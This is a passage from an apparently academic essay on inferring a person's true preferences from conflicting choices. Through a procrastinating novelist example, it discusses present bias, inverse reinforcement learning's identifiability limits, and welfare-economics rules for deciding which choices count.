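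One such difference is that a task may take more effort the longer it is delayed. Suppose Nadia is sophisticated, her β is one half, and a compulsory task will take 0.9 units of effort today, 1 tomorrow or 1.5 the day after. If tomorrow is the last possible day, she leaves the task until then, because 1 unit tomorrow feels like 0.5 today. If the third day is available, she foresees that tomorrow she will put the task off again, because 1.5 units a day later will feel like 0.75, which is less than 1. Today, doing the task on the third day also feels like 0.75, which is more than 0.5, so she would like to rule out the third day now.

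### Revised plans and varied menus

An observer can compare Nadia's Monday plans with what she does on Tuesdays, but she may have learned something in between, for example that she has a headache. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, studied experiments that ask people to choose in advance and then again later. They considered single-peaked preferences, in which a person has one favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. Revised choices then refute time consistency only if, for some pair of options, the later ranking is always the reverse of the earlier one. If Nadia plans to write two pages and only sometimes does, tiring Tuesdays could explain the times she doesn't. Such complete reversals are rare, but Strack and Taubinsky show that researchers can identify time inconsistency where they can measure in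 money how much people prefer one option to another.

Most evidence for hyperbolic discounting comes from choices made at a single time. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) ran experiments that separately tested whether people keep to their earlier choice when the day comes, and at least half of the subjects did.

Another approach is to look for changes that affect what Nadia will get later but not what she enjoys tonight, such as a rise in publishers' advances. Economists call the assumption that tonight's enjoyment stays the same an exclusion restriction. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) found that β and δ are usually identifiable in this way for sophisticated people. Both parameters are still hard to estimate precisely, because such changes don't capture preference reversals well.

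Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) note in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* that an observer who sees only what a person does cannot see the plans they abandon. They prove that several choices by the same person, made from varied menus, can still refute the naive or the sophisticated model.

Suppose Nadia spends a week each spring in one of two hotels, the Grand or the Royal. One year only the Royal has televisions, and the next year only the Grand does. Both times she picks the hotel without them, and writes. A naive Nadia would expect to keep to her plans, so she could have planned to write at either hotel. Her first choice would mean that she preferred writing at the Grand to writing at the Royal, and her second would mean the reverse. Neither she nor a Nadia with no present bias could therefore have made both choices. A sophisticated Nadia could, because she would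 know that she'd end up watching any television in the room.

Now suppose that both hotels have televisions but only one has desks, and again it is a different one each year. Nadia picks the hotel with desks both times and watches television anyway. If she were sophisticated, she would have known that she was choosing between television at the Grand and television at the Royal, so her two choices would contradict each other. If she is naive, her choices are consistent, because each year she expected to write.

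These arguments assume that Nadia isn't indifferent between the hotels and that nothing else about them changed. If rooms without televisions are also quieter, writing in one is a different option from writing in a room with a television, much as taking the last slice of cake differs from taking one of two. The tests also need several choices by one person from overlapping menus, which are easier to arrange in a laboratory than to find in a survey. They can show how well Nadia foresees her own behaviour, but not how much the novel is worth to her.

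### When the observer knows everything she would do

An observer could know what Nadia would do in every possible situation, including if a publisher wrote to her or her writing group turned out to be kind, and still be unable to determine from that alone what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number to each act in each situation, and the planner turns any reward function into behaviour, so it contains all the person's rationality and all their biases. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both. But for every reward function, there is some planner that turns it into exactly what Nadia does. The proof is very short, since one such planner ignores the rewards and does what Nadia does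 anyway. These pairs all fit her behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Always picks the act with the highest reward | 1 for whatever Nadia would do, 0 for anything else |
| Always picks the act with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever Nadia would do, 0 for anything else |
| Ignores rewards and does what Nadia would do | 0 for everything |
| Has present bias | High for finishing the novel, modest for television |

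In the first row, Nadia is perfectly rational and wants exactly the life she has. In the second, she is perfectly anti-rational and has the opposite preferences. The two minus signs cancel, so she does the same things in both rows.

Choosing the simplest pair, as scientists often do with theories that fit equally well, doesn't favour the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces Nadia's behaviour, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The first three pairs add only a line or two to such a description, so they are about as simple as any pair can be. The sensible pair is longer because it has to specify both what Nadia values and how her biases distort her choices. Reversing every reward in the sensible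 pair, and having the planner reverse them back, also gives a pair of almost the same length, so we can't even use simplicity to decide whether Nadia likes the novel or hates it.

The argument is partly informal. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their conclusion holds for reasonable languages, but no one has settled what makes a language reasonable.

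Nobody thinks that Nadia is a perfect anti-planner who hates everything she does, but Armstrong and Mindermann hold that her behaviour alone can't rule this out. They call the extra premises needed to do so normative assumptions, and compare their result to Hume's view that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. People evidently share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

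Quite weak assumptions already help. If people do better than chance at getting what they want, we can reject the second row of the table. To reject the first, we might add that people want a fairly small number of lasting things and sometimes fail to get them. This is roughly how the models of donuts and procrastination reached sensible conclusions. Their designers started with a short list of possible values and biases, so the strange pairs were never candidates. In symbols, the probability of Nadia's behaviour given a reward function R is

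P(behaviour | R) = sum over planners p of P(behaviour | R, p) × P(p).

The observer can't calculate the left side without P(p), which is how probable each way of planning is before the observer sees what she does. The friend who needed to know how common habitual delayers are was missing a small part of P(p).

Evolutionary psychology might supply some of these probabilities. One proposal is that human biases were good ways of using limited mental resources in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely hard to work this out in practice. The approach would also require people's goals to roughly match what evolution selected for, which they do not.

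Asking Nadia what she wants doesn't avoid the problem either, because her answer is one more act. An anti-rational Nadia who hated the novel would say that she loved it. To learn from her answer, we have to make the very reasonable assumption that what people say they want is usually connected to what they do want.

Economists who study paternalism, meaning policies that steer or restrict people for their own good, face the same problem. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, warn that data on choices don't separate people's preferences from their departures from rationality. They restate a result that shows how much this can matter. Suppose one treatment works for 60 per cent of patients and another for 50 per cent, and a planner must either impose one or let patients choose. It could be that every patient would benefit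 from at least one treatment and 10 per cent would benefit from both. In that case, all of them recover if they choose well, but only 10 per cent recover if everyone who would benefit from just one treatment picks the other. The planner therefore can't tell from the two success rates alone whether free choice would be better or worse than imposing the first treatment.

### Models that are nearly right

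In practice, an observer picks a plausible model of how people decide and hopes that small errors in it will cause only small errors in the conclusions. In machine learning, inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that any realistic model of human behaviour could be free of error, except perhaps in narrow domains. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far small errors in the model could distort the inferred reward function.

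One of their theorems shows that if the observer's discount rate is wrong by any amount, however small, the inferred reward function can be almost unrelated to the true one. Suppose the observer thinks Nadia's δ is 0.99 a day, when it is really 0.98. At the observer's rate, a loss of 99 units today followed by a gain of 100 tomorrow is worth zero, because 0.99 × 100 is 99. The observer could therefore assume that starting to write brings Nadia an extra loss of 99 units, always followed by a gain of 100 the next day, without changing any of the model's predictions. At Nadia's real rate, the pair is worth −1. The observer could also have assumed a loss of 99,000 and a gain of 100,000, which at her real rate is worth −1,000 and might outweigh everything she cares about.

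Skalse and Abate proved a similar theorem for small mistakes about what a person's acts lead to. Small errors in the record of behaviour can also mislead. If Nadia very slightly prefers writing, she might write on 51 per cent of evenings, and if she very slightly prefers television, on 49 per cent. The records would look nearly identical, although the preferences are opposite. Mistaking one preference for the other would do her little harm, at least in this case. If the observer misjudges how reliably she picks the better option, that error doesn't change the inferred ranking. It only makes all the inferred rewards too large or too small by the same factor.

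These results describe what an observer can guarantee in the worst case, which includes implausible possibilities such as Nadia losing 99,000 units whenever she picks up a pen. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of these problems, as long as the restrictions don't exclude the true one. But choosing those restrictions again requires prior assumptions about what people are like.

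Modelling a person's discounting correctly doesn't remove the ambiguity. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) give the example of a gym membership. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step later are worth 30. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the outset, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home. A sophisticated person would foresee this and never join, just like someone who saw no value in exercise. In this example, noise in their choices might reveal the difference, but Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, even unlimited data on a sophisticated person's behaviour doesn't reveal enough about the rewards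 to identify the best course of action for them.

A wrong model can also pass the most common test, which is whether it predicts well. In Steinhardt and Evans' example, a person spends 99 days on boring tasks to reach an important goal. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts those 99 days well. But if a shortcut to the goal then appeared, the model would wrongly predict that the person would keep doing the boring tasks.

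A model that includes a person's real long-term goal may not predict their behaviour any better on most days. One objection is that the goal should show in the details, since people who study for an exam read differently from people who like reading. Steinhardt and Evans think this objection is reasonable but not decisive. They point out that, by 2017, language models that ignored grammatical structure had predicted words better than models that included it, even though linguists expected the opposite.

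The available records make long-term goals even harder to see. Internet companies mostly have short records of many people, and when they do follow one person for years, they see only what that person does online. A company might record that Nadia read about Victorian shipping for three weeks without ever learning that she was doing it for chapter nine.

### Bob the smoker

The shortcut would at least expose the model that likes boring tasks. Steinhardt and Evans also describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment existed that always worked. He may be in denial about what smoking does to him, or he may think he would go back to it whatever happened. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in a very wide range of circumstances, including ones that have never arisen, but most people would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes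 at random moments.

This is a problem for the proposal that a person's real preferences are those that predict their behaviour in other situations. A defender could look for a situation that Bob's theory gets wrong. Suppose his craving vanished overnight without his having to decide anything, and he never smoked again. That would be some evidence that the craving had been making him smoke. But it could also mean that Bob used to value smoking and has lost the taste for it, as people lose their taste for sweet drinks. Steinhardt and Evans think that people choose between such theories using their experience of addiction and their insight into what others value, and that this is hard to turn into formal assumptions.

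### Evidence from the brain

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behaviour, but a brain scan might show something of the planner itself. In *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Zhu (2026) asks when such evidence could show whether a choice was good for the person who made it.

The best-known signal of this kind comes from dopamine neurons, whose activity resembles a prediction error, the difference between what an animal receives and what it expected. Zhu simulates a learner who sees a cue ten steps before a reward worth 1 unit. At first the error is 1 when the reward arrives. After 300 trials the error is about 0.82 at the cue and 0 at the reward, because the learner now expects the reward. If the reward then does not come, the error is −1. So measuring this signal can provide evidence about a person's expectations even when those expectations make no difference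 to their choices.

Zhu applies this to two accounts of how people start smoking. In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 theory of rational addiction, smokers take the future into account and smoking serves their stable goals. In the rival account, cues such as the sight of a cigarette temporarily shift weight from people's long-run interests to their short-run ones. Both accounts can predict the same pattern of uptake, response to an expected price rise and expressed wish to stop, but they imply different prediction errors for the same choices. Zhu proves that brain data can separate two such models, provided that researchers decide in advance how the signals may relate to the quantities in the models, and that the models then imply different signals.

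The separation is currently possible only in theory. Most of the studies Zhu cites measured animals, or people looking at pictures and other cues, rather than decisions to buy cigarettes. The link between dopamine and prediction errors is also best established in simple conditioning experiments.

Suppose better studies showed that Bob smokes because cues set off his craving. We would know more about his planner, and the theory that he calmly values smoking would be much less plausible. We would still have to decide whether his long-run interests should count for more than the wishes he has when he sees a cigarette. Zhu proves that neither behavioural nor brain data can decide this, because the standard for judging Bob's welfare plays no part in producing his acts or his brain signals. The British government faced the same choice over the Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which restricts tobacco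 sales by date of birth. In its impact assessment, it used no brain measurements and judged the policy largely by the deaths and illness it would prevent. According to Zhu, brain data could have helped to test whether addiction was distorting teenagers' choices, but the government would still have needed a separate argument for judging the law by health.

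## Rules for deciding which choices count

When people's choices conflict, anyone who wants to act in their interests has to decide which choices to follow. *Debiasing or regularisation?* describes finding a method for this as one of the biggest problems in behavioural economics. Economists and philosophers have proposed several general rules, which we can compare by applying them to the same data.

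Suppose we follow Nadia for ten weeks. Every Sunday she books the coming Tuesday evening for writing, but she is free to change her mind when Tuesday comes. She writes on three of the ten Tuesdays and watches television on the other seven. We assume that on Sundays she expects to keep the booking, so that making it is a real choice between two ways to spend the evening.

Reversals like hers are common. Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference?* describes an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which people chose a snack a week ahead, without knowing that they would get to choose again. Of those who picked a healthy snack, between 62 and 82 per cent switched to an unhealthy one when the time came to eat it, depending on how hungry they were on each occasion.

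### Counting choices

One rule is to go by what Nadia chose most often. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, extend this idea to any number of options with what they call the swaps index. The observer takes a possible ranking and goes through the person's choices one by one, counting how many of the available options the ranking places above the one the person took. The best ranking is the one with the smallest total. In symbols, the index is

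I = min over rankings P of Σ f(A, a) × (number of options in A that P places above a),

where f(A, a) is the share of observations in which the person faced the set of options A and chose a. An index of 0 means that one ranking explains every choice.

With only two options, each choice that contradicts the ranking adds one swap:

| Choices counted | Swaps if writing ranks first | Swaps if television ranks first | Best ranking |
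|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Sundays and ten Tuesdays | 7 | 13 | Writing first |
| Ten Tuesdays | 7 | 3 | Television first |
| One booking for all ten weeks, and ten Tuesdays | 7 | 4 | Television first |

When all twenty choices are counted, the rule ranks writing first, with an index of 7/20, or 0.35. That is a poor fit, because the index cannot exceed 0.5 when there are two options. Apesteguia and Ballester recommend drawing more cautious conclusions about a person's welfare when the index is high.

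The last row of the table is more worrying. If Nadia had booked all ten Tuesdays at once, she would have had the same plan and spent her evenings the same way, but the rule would favour television. It seems wrong that her interests should depend on whether she books the evenings together or separately.

The index treats some choices as worse than others when there are more than two options. Taking the second-best of ten options adds one swap, while taking the worst adds nine. Houtman and Maks proposed a simpler measure in 1985. It is the smallest number of observations we would have to remove to make the rest consistent, so it would treat the two choices alike.

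The rule relies on the premise that people choose better options more often than worse ones. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that if this holds for every pair of options, across all the occasions when both were available, then the person's true ranking has the fewest swaps. The premise holds in many models of random error, including one in which a person usually picks the best option but sometimes picks another at random. Lu and Netzer extend the result to consumers' purchases, but find that some models of interest violate the condition they need. Apesteguia and Ballester note that the premise can fail when people often overlook good options and so rarely choose them.

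Nadia's changes of mind all happen on Tuesdays, so they aren't random slips. If watching television is a mistake, she makes it on most Tuesdays, and counting her Tuesday choices would give the wrong answer. If it isn't a mistake, it is hard to see why ten diary entries should outweigh it.

### Requiring unanimity

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a much more cautious rule in 2009. Under this rule, one option is better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. As Ferreira explains, they describe each choice by the options on offer and an "ancillary condition", any feature of the situation that may affect what the person does but that the observer regards as irrelevant to which outcome is better. The default option is one example. If we treat the day Nadia chooses on as another, the rule ranks writing above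 television only if she chooses writing every Sunday and every Tuesday.

She does not always choose the same option, so the rule ranks neither above the other. The result would be the same if she had watched television on only one Tuesday in a thousand. Ferreira notes that the rule tends to rank fewer pairs of options as the observer sees more choices, because a single exception breaks a unanimous pattern and later choices cannot restore it.

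The rule can still put limits on how much a choice is worth. Suppose that on Sundays Nadia would pay up to 8 dollars to spend Tuesday writing instead of watching television, but that on some Tuesdays she would want 4 dollars to make the same switch. The switch is then worth somewhere between −4 and 8 dollars to her. If a friend offers her 5 dollars to write, she is better off accepting by the standards of either day. If she would have to rent a room for 10 dollars to write, she is better off watching television at home. If she would be paid less than 4 dollars or charged less than 8, the rule does not determine which option is better.

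In 2016 Bernheim showed that anyone who accepts three requirements has to accept this rule:

- The ranking must not contain circles.
- If a person never chooses one option when another is available, the other must rank higher.
- If a person chose an option, the ranking must not place anything else that was available above it.

Under the last requirement, a single choice is enough to rule out any ranking that contradicts it. Bernheim's reason is that the observer should already have removed any identifiable mistakes, so calling one of the remaining choices a mistake would be inconsistent. The swaps index violates this requirement. It ranks writing first, which implies that Nadia chose badly on seven Tuesdays, and the only evidence for this is that she chose differently on other days.

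The two rules can also contradict each other. In an example adapted from Apesteguia and Ballester, Nadia has twenty free evenings. On nine of them the iron is broken, and she writes instead of watching television. On nine others her laptop is broken, and she watches television instead of ironing. One evening everything works, and she watches television. On the last evening the television is broken, and she irons instead of writing. The swaps index ranks writing first, television second and ironing last, with two swaps. The unanimity rule ranks ironing above writing, because she never wrote when she could have ironed. That ranking rests on the two evenings when she could do either, and leaves out the other eighteen, which suggest that she prefers writing to ironing.

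A gap in the rule sometimes matters less than we might expect. Bernheim describes a study of 401(k) plans (American workplace pensions) that he carried out with Fradkin and Popov. Many workers stay at their employer's default contribution rate, as if changing it would be extremely costly. Economists disagree about whether these apparent costs are real. But when the researchers compared defaults, counting the costs in full or heavily discounting them made surprisingly little difference. This is because only workers who change their contribution bear the cost, and those workers behave as if it is fairly low.

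### Discarding mistakes

Before applying the unanimity rule, Bernheim and Rangel allow the observer to discard suspect choices. Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against the person's true preferences, but this is circular if they also infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. Bernheim's later account avoids the circle by asking what the person understood. A choice is a mistake if it meets two conditions:

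- The person misunderstood the options or their consequences, in a way that conflicts with information they had.
- The person would have chosen another of the available options in a setting where that misunderstanding did not arise.

In Bernheim and Rangel's example, an American visitor to London looks left, sees no traffic and steps in front of a bus coming from the right. The visitor knows that the British drive on the left but doesn't use that knowledge, and would have waited if they had looked the other way. By the same definition, Nadia's walk to the closed cafe was a mistake only if she had already been told that it was closed on Saturdays.

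Regret alone doesn't show that someone made a mistake. If Nadia says on Wednesday, "I wish I had written", she may simply see things differently now that the programme is over. If she says, "I forgot that the group was meeting tonight, or I would have written", she has identified a fact that she knew and failed to use. If this explains two of the seven Tuesdays she watched television, the observer can discard those two, but the other five still prevent the rule from giving an answer. Nadia can also make mistakes on Sundays, for example by forgetting that she always comes home exhausted on Tuesdays.

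Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi show how to look for mistakes of this kind. One investment earns 6 per cent a day on 10 dollars, compounded for 15 days, and so pays 10 × 1.06^15, or 23.97 dollars. Another pays 24 dollars after 15 days. If someone would pay more for one than for the other, and also fails a test on compound interest, the observer has grounds for discarding their choices about the first investment and trusting their choices about the second. They used this method to evaluate a course in financial education. People learned a good deal about compound interest, and on average they changed what they would pay in the right direction. But they were responding to the course's motivational rhetoric rather than its content, so they changed what they would pay indiscriminately and did not make better choices overall.

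Bernheim is strict about the evidence for deciding which choices count. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found in 2009 that shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax than when the shop added it at the till, and they based their welfare analysis on the choices made with the tax on the tag. Bernheim objects that, according to the researchers' own survey, shoppers knew about the tax. The tags might have changed what shoppers cared about at that moment by reminding them that part of the money would go to the government.

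Under this account, people have the final say on which outcomes they prefer, but they can be wrong about how to get them. This distinction between ends and means helps when someone has forgotten a date or misunderstood how interest works, but not if Nadia knows exactly what she is giving up on Tuesday and prefers television anyway. Bernheim makes an exception for drug addiction, because he thinks there is evidence that drugs make the brain exaggerate the link between cues and rewards, but he does not extend it to every reversal.

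The rule can also go wrong if the observer fails to notice a misunderstanding. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025) cites a 2012 result by Masatlioglu and others that the unanimity rule can give the wrong preference when people don't pay attention to all their options. If a film club advertises only on a noticeboard that Nadia never reads, she will watch television on every club night. An observer using the rule will then conclude that she is better off with television, although she might have loved the club.

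### Trusting some circumstances more than others

An observer can give more weight to choices people make in favourable circumstances, instead of looking for errors one at a time. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) define "normative preferences" as those that represent a person's actual interests. They think choices are less likely to reveal these preferences when people passively accept a default, face a complex decision, have little experience, have been exposed to marketing, or must weigh the present against the future. They describe six ways to learn about normative preferences in such cases, and regard these methods as complementary because none is ideal.

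Structural estimation fits a model of both preferences and biases, then uses explicit assumptions to decide which estimates count. For Nadia, an economist might estimate how much she values an evening's writing and how present-biased she is, and then ignore the bias. But the results depend heavily on the model. In the softmax model used earlier, with writing worth 7 units later, television worth 6 now and a β of 0.75, she would watch television on 68 per cent of Tuesdays, which fits the data well. But the model also predicts that she would book television on 32 per cent of Sundays, so the chance of ten writing bookings in a row is only about 2 per cent. The economist would have to change the estimates or assume that she chooses more carefully on Sundays. Ignoring β would still be a separate ethical assumption even if the model fitted perfectly.

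Defaults are the clearest case for making people decide actively. At four American companies that Beshears and colleagues discuss, 25 to 43 per cent of workers were in the pension plan six months after being hired if they had to sign up, compared with 86 to 96 per cent if the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave. Workers can't have preferred both outcomes, and many seem to have stayed with the default out of inertia. At another company, two thirds of the workers who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of these planned to save more within two months, but almost none did.

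One employer required new workers to say yes or no to enrolment within 30 days, and about 95 per cent answered. Enrolment was higher than when workers had to opt in and lower than when they were enrolled automatically, but slightly closer to the automatic rate. *What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices?* (Choukhmane and de Silva, 2024) uses workers' active responses to different default funds in a similar way, to separate their attitudes to risk from the frictions that keep them from changing their investments.

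Nadia may end up watching television because she sits down near the remote. To test this, her friends could ask her to text them "writing" or "television" at seven each Tuesday. If she then wrote on most Tuesdays, inertia would explain many of her earlier lapses. But she would still be deciding about that same evening, so the texts would not remove present bias.

Experience can also make choices more trustworthy. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as people who have held their cards for at least four years, and after paying a fee they are a third less likely to pay it again the next month. Beshears and colleagues infer that most of the early fees were mistakes. If so, Nadia's later Tuesdays should count for more than her earlier ones, and the rule would favour writing if she wrote on the last three and television if she wrote on the first three. But experience is a poor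 guide when feedback is slow. Most people save for retirement only once, and Nadia has never finished a novel. Her later choices may also just be habits.

Another approach is to average over many people. If their errors cancel out, their average behaviour shows roughly what people tend to want. But the average cannot show what Nadia wants if she differs from it, and shared errors do not cancel out. For example, Beshears and colleagues cite a survey in which workers, on average, rated their own employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund. Similarly, if most novelists are present-biased, their average behaviour on a Tuesday would reflect the same mistake Nadia makes.

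The observer can also use what people say. In the United States in 2000, 70 per cent of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41 per cent had stopped for at least a day in the previous year while trying to. Reports can also be collected before a choice is made. We can ask a diner four hours before dinner how many courses she plans to eat, but we can't watch her order until she gets there. In an experiment with investment funds, people who chose funds with low fees were more confident in their choices than those who chose funds with high fees, so confidence may help to show which choices deserve more weight. How much weight to give reports that conflict with acts is partly a statistical question.

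Finally, the observer can give more weight to people who understand the decision and have nothing to gain from it. Nadia's friends might ask a novelist who has finished several books how she spends her Tuesdays. Teaching Nadia herself may not help much. Researchers surveyed workers over 59 and a half, who could withdraw their employer's matching pension contributions without penalty. The two-page survey explained the match, but workers who hadn't joined the plan still didn't join. Teaching can also become marketing, and then the "informed" choice is partly the teacher's.

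All six approaches assume that people choose in their own interests once a particular obstacle is removed. The assumption fails when another obstacle remains, or when what looks like an obstacle is part of what the person values. Beshears and colleagues therefore think governments should give advice that people are free to ignore when the different measures tend to agree, and stay out when they conflict. Nadia's friends could follow the same policy, but they can't tell from her twenty choices alone whether the measures agree.

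### People whose choices stay the same

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, look for people who would make the same choice regardless of the circumstances. In their example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data. If customers have to opt in, 40 per cent give permission, compared with 65 per cent if they have to opt out. Each customer faces only one of the two policies, so we can't directly observe who would have chosen differently under the other.

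Goldin and Reck make four assumptions. The policy does not change what customers prefer. Which policy a customer faces is unrelated to how they would choose. Customers who would make the same choice under both policies prefer what they choose. If the policy affects a customer, it pushes them towards the default. A customer who chooses against the default must therefore be unaffected by the policy.

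Forty per cent of customers give permission even when they have to opt in, so they would give it under either default. Another 35 per cent refuse even when they have to opt out, so they would always refuse. Of these consistent customers, who make up 75 per cent of the total, 40/75, or about 53 per cent, prefer to give permission. The other 25 per cent follow the default, so their preferences remain unknown. The share of all customers who prefer to give permission is therefore between 40 per cent, if everyone who follows the default prefers to refuse, and 65 per cent, if they all prefer to give it.

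To narrow that range, researchers have to make an assumption about the people who follow the default, such as that they have the same preferences as consistent people of the same age and income. Researchers could also make some participants more susceptible to the default, for example by having them memorise a ten-digit number, and see whose choices change. Goldin and Reck applied their methods to pension enrolment and found that a sizable majority of the consistent workers preferred to join. Workers' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they preferred to join, so the consistent workers were not representative of all workers.

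The time at which someone chooses can also be a frame. We see both of Nadia's choices for each week, so we don't have to infer which ones are consistent. They agree in three weeks, and in all three she chose writing. If she is willing to write even on Tuesday, she prefers writing with or without the extra weight on the present, so we can conclude that writing was better in those weeks without deciding which day's choice should count. But those may have been Tuesdays when nothing good was on. To conclude that writing was also better in the other seven weeks, we would have to assume that those weeks were similar, and her change of mind is some evidence that they weren't.

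The method also misses any bias that affects a person in every frame the observer sees. Suppose we observed Nadia only on Tuesdays, and tossed a coin to decide whether the television was already on when she came home. If she watched it either way, we would count her as consistent, but present bias might be the reason in both cases.

### Whose time perspective counts

Each of these rules requires deciding whether Nadia judges better on Sunday than on Tuesday. Economists who adopt O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run perspective say she does, so they would treat β as an error and conclude that writing is better for her on all ten Tuesdays.

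One argument for this view is that a good does not become more valuable just because it is available now. Beshears and colleagues cite a line of economists, from Ramsey to Sen, who held that only the risk of dying justifies giving less weight to later well-being. In 1996 a 40-year-old American had about a 0.2 per cent chance of dying within a year, whereas households' saving decisions imply that they discount the future by about 5 per cent a year. But besides removing present bias, accepting this premise would also mean overruling someone who never breaks a plan and simply prefers to have things sooner.

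A narrower argument starts from Nadia's own choices. On any given Tuesday she makes an exception only for that evening, and still wants to write on later Tuesdays. Suppose there were a separate Nadia for each day, and all of them up to week ten voted on how to spend the tenth Tuesday evening. Only the one on the sofa that evening would vote for television. This is a decent reason to suspect the exception. But she is also the only one who would have to give up the programme. And we can't learn how later Nadias would vote by watching them choose, because none of their choices can change a Tuesday that has passed. Bernheim criticises economists who fill this gap by assuming that people are indifferent to their own past.

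Bernheim thinks that favouring Sunday's choice is itself a value judgement. The same behaviour fits a theory in which happiness comes from living in the moment and people over-intellectualise when they plan. People often say that nobody on their deathbed wishes they had spent more time at the office. Bernheim wonders whether economists who recommend the long-run view to everyone are just "successful workaholics" who believe that others should be more like them. He thinks people weigh their experiences afresh each time they choose, so their judgements on Sunday and Tuesday may differ without either being a distortion of an underlying ranking. This resembles the objection to the idea of an inner rational agent.

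Shifts of attention could produce such differences. In an example that DesRoches takes from Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, Joe chooses cake in the cafeteria while looking at it, and regrets the choice while looking at his waist in the mirror. Similarly, a diary may remind Nadia of the book on Sunday, and the sofa may remind her of how tired she is on Tuesday.

Giving both days equal standing brings back the unanimity rule, which gives no answer when Nadia's choices on the two days conflict. Someone acting for her still has to choose. Suppose her sister must decide whether to take the television away for Tuesday evening, and tries to do whatever Nadia would do at the moment of deciding. If the sister decides on Sunday, she will take it, and if she waits until Tuesday, she will probably leave it. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, finds this implication peculiar, because the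 time at which a planner decides shouldn't affect how well off the person is.

Under Ferreira's rule, a choice counts only if the person says, at the time of the evaluation, that they would want themselves to repeat it. This can differ from what they think they would do. In a 2012 study by Daniel Benjamin and others, 929 people considered hypothetical choices, such as one between a job with more sleep and a job with more pay, and said which option they thought they would choose and which they would want themselves to choose. The two answers differed 28 per cent of the time. If we ask Nadia after the ten weeks and she says she would want to repeat the writing, her seven evenings of television no longer count, but they still count if she says she needed the rest.

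This rule replaces two perspectives with a third by giving authority to the person's view at the time of asking. Nadia may answer one way at breakfast on Wednesday and another way on a Tuesday night with the remote in her hand. Ferreira accepts that such answers can change and are unreliable unless people are honest and informed and have thought about the question.

DesRoches tries to give plans an authority that does not change from day to day. If Nadia has a value commitment to writing like Joe's to his health, it lasts from Sunday to Tuesday, and her Sunday booking counts because it carries out that commitment. DesRoches calls the preferences people express by following such plans "values-based preferences". He treats their satisfaction as evidence that a person is better off, but does not claim that being better off consists in satisfying them.

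Following the philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, DesRoches distinguishes three ways to handle a plan. A myopic Nadia books the evening and then does whatever seems best on Tuesday. A sophisticated Nadia takes the television to her sister's flat, as before. A resolute Nadia leaves the television where it is and writes because she decided to. In DesRoches's example, a sophisticated Joe drinks a litre of water before lunch to curb his craving for cake, and feels uncomfortable, while a resolute Joe just takes the fruit.

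DesRoches argues that people should be resolute when it leaves them better off both when they plan and when they act. Being resolute is better for Nadia than being sophisticated, because she writes either way but doesn't have to carry a television across town. It is not better than being myopic when the time comes to act. In the earlier figures, television was worth 6 units to her on Tuesday and writing only 5.25, so by Tuesday's standards she does best by breaking the plan. The argument is therefore a reason to use willpower instead of moving the television, but not a reason for someone who would rather watch it to write. To justify keeping the plan in that case, DesRoches has to rely on the authority of the commitment.

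If Nadia has that commitment, most of the Tuesdays she spends watching television probably go against it. A plan can allow for some evenings off, but if Tuesday is her only free evening, she is writing about sixteen times a year, and a novel that takes 300 evenings would take her about nineteen years.

But Nadia's bookings don't prove that she has the commitment, since she might make them out of habit. She might also be committed to something that conflicts with the plan. Infante and his co-authors imagine a man, Joe, who thinks that resoluteness is a virtue but that life should also leave room for spontaneity. If Nadia valued both, she would still have to decide each Tuesday whether to keep to the plan that evening.

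## Combining what people say with what they do

Nadia's friends have heard what she says about the novel and seen what she does with her evenings. The rules for conflicting choices were meant to help them decide which should count. Statisticians usually start more modestly, by treating statements and acts as two measurements of one person and allowing for the errors in each.

Suppose the friends want to know how many evenings Nadia will write next month. She says 20. They know from other writers that such forecasts are 8 evenings too high on average, so they correct hers to 12, and that corrected forecasts still have a standard deviation of 4 evenings around what people actually do. Last month she wrote on 6 evenings. One month's count predicts the next without any average error, and with a standard deviation of 2. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate weights each figure by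 one over its squared standard deviation:

(12/4² + 6/2²) / (1/4² + 1/2²) = 7.2 evenings

If the friends asked Nadia again every Sunday, they could average out some of the random error in her forecasts, but not her optimism. They can learn about her optimism only by comparing forecasts with what people later did.

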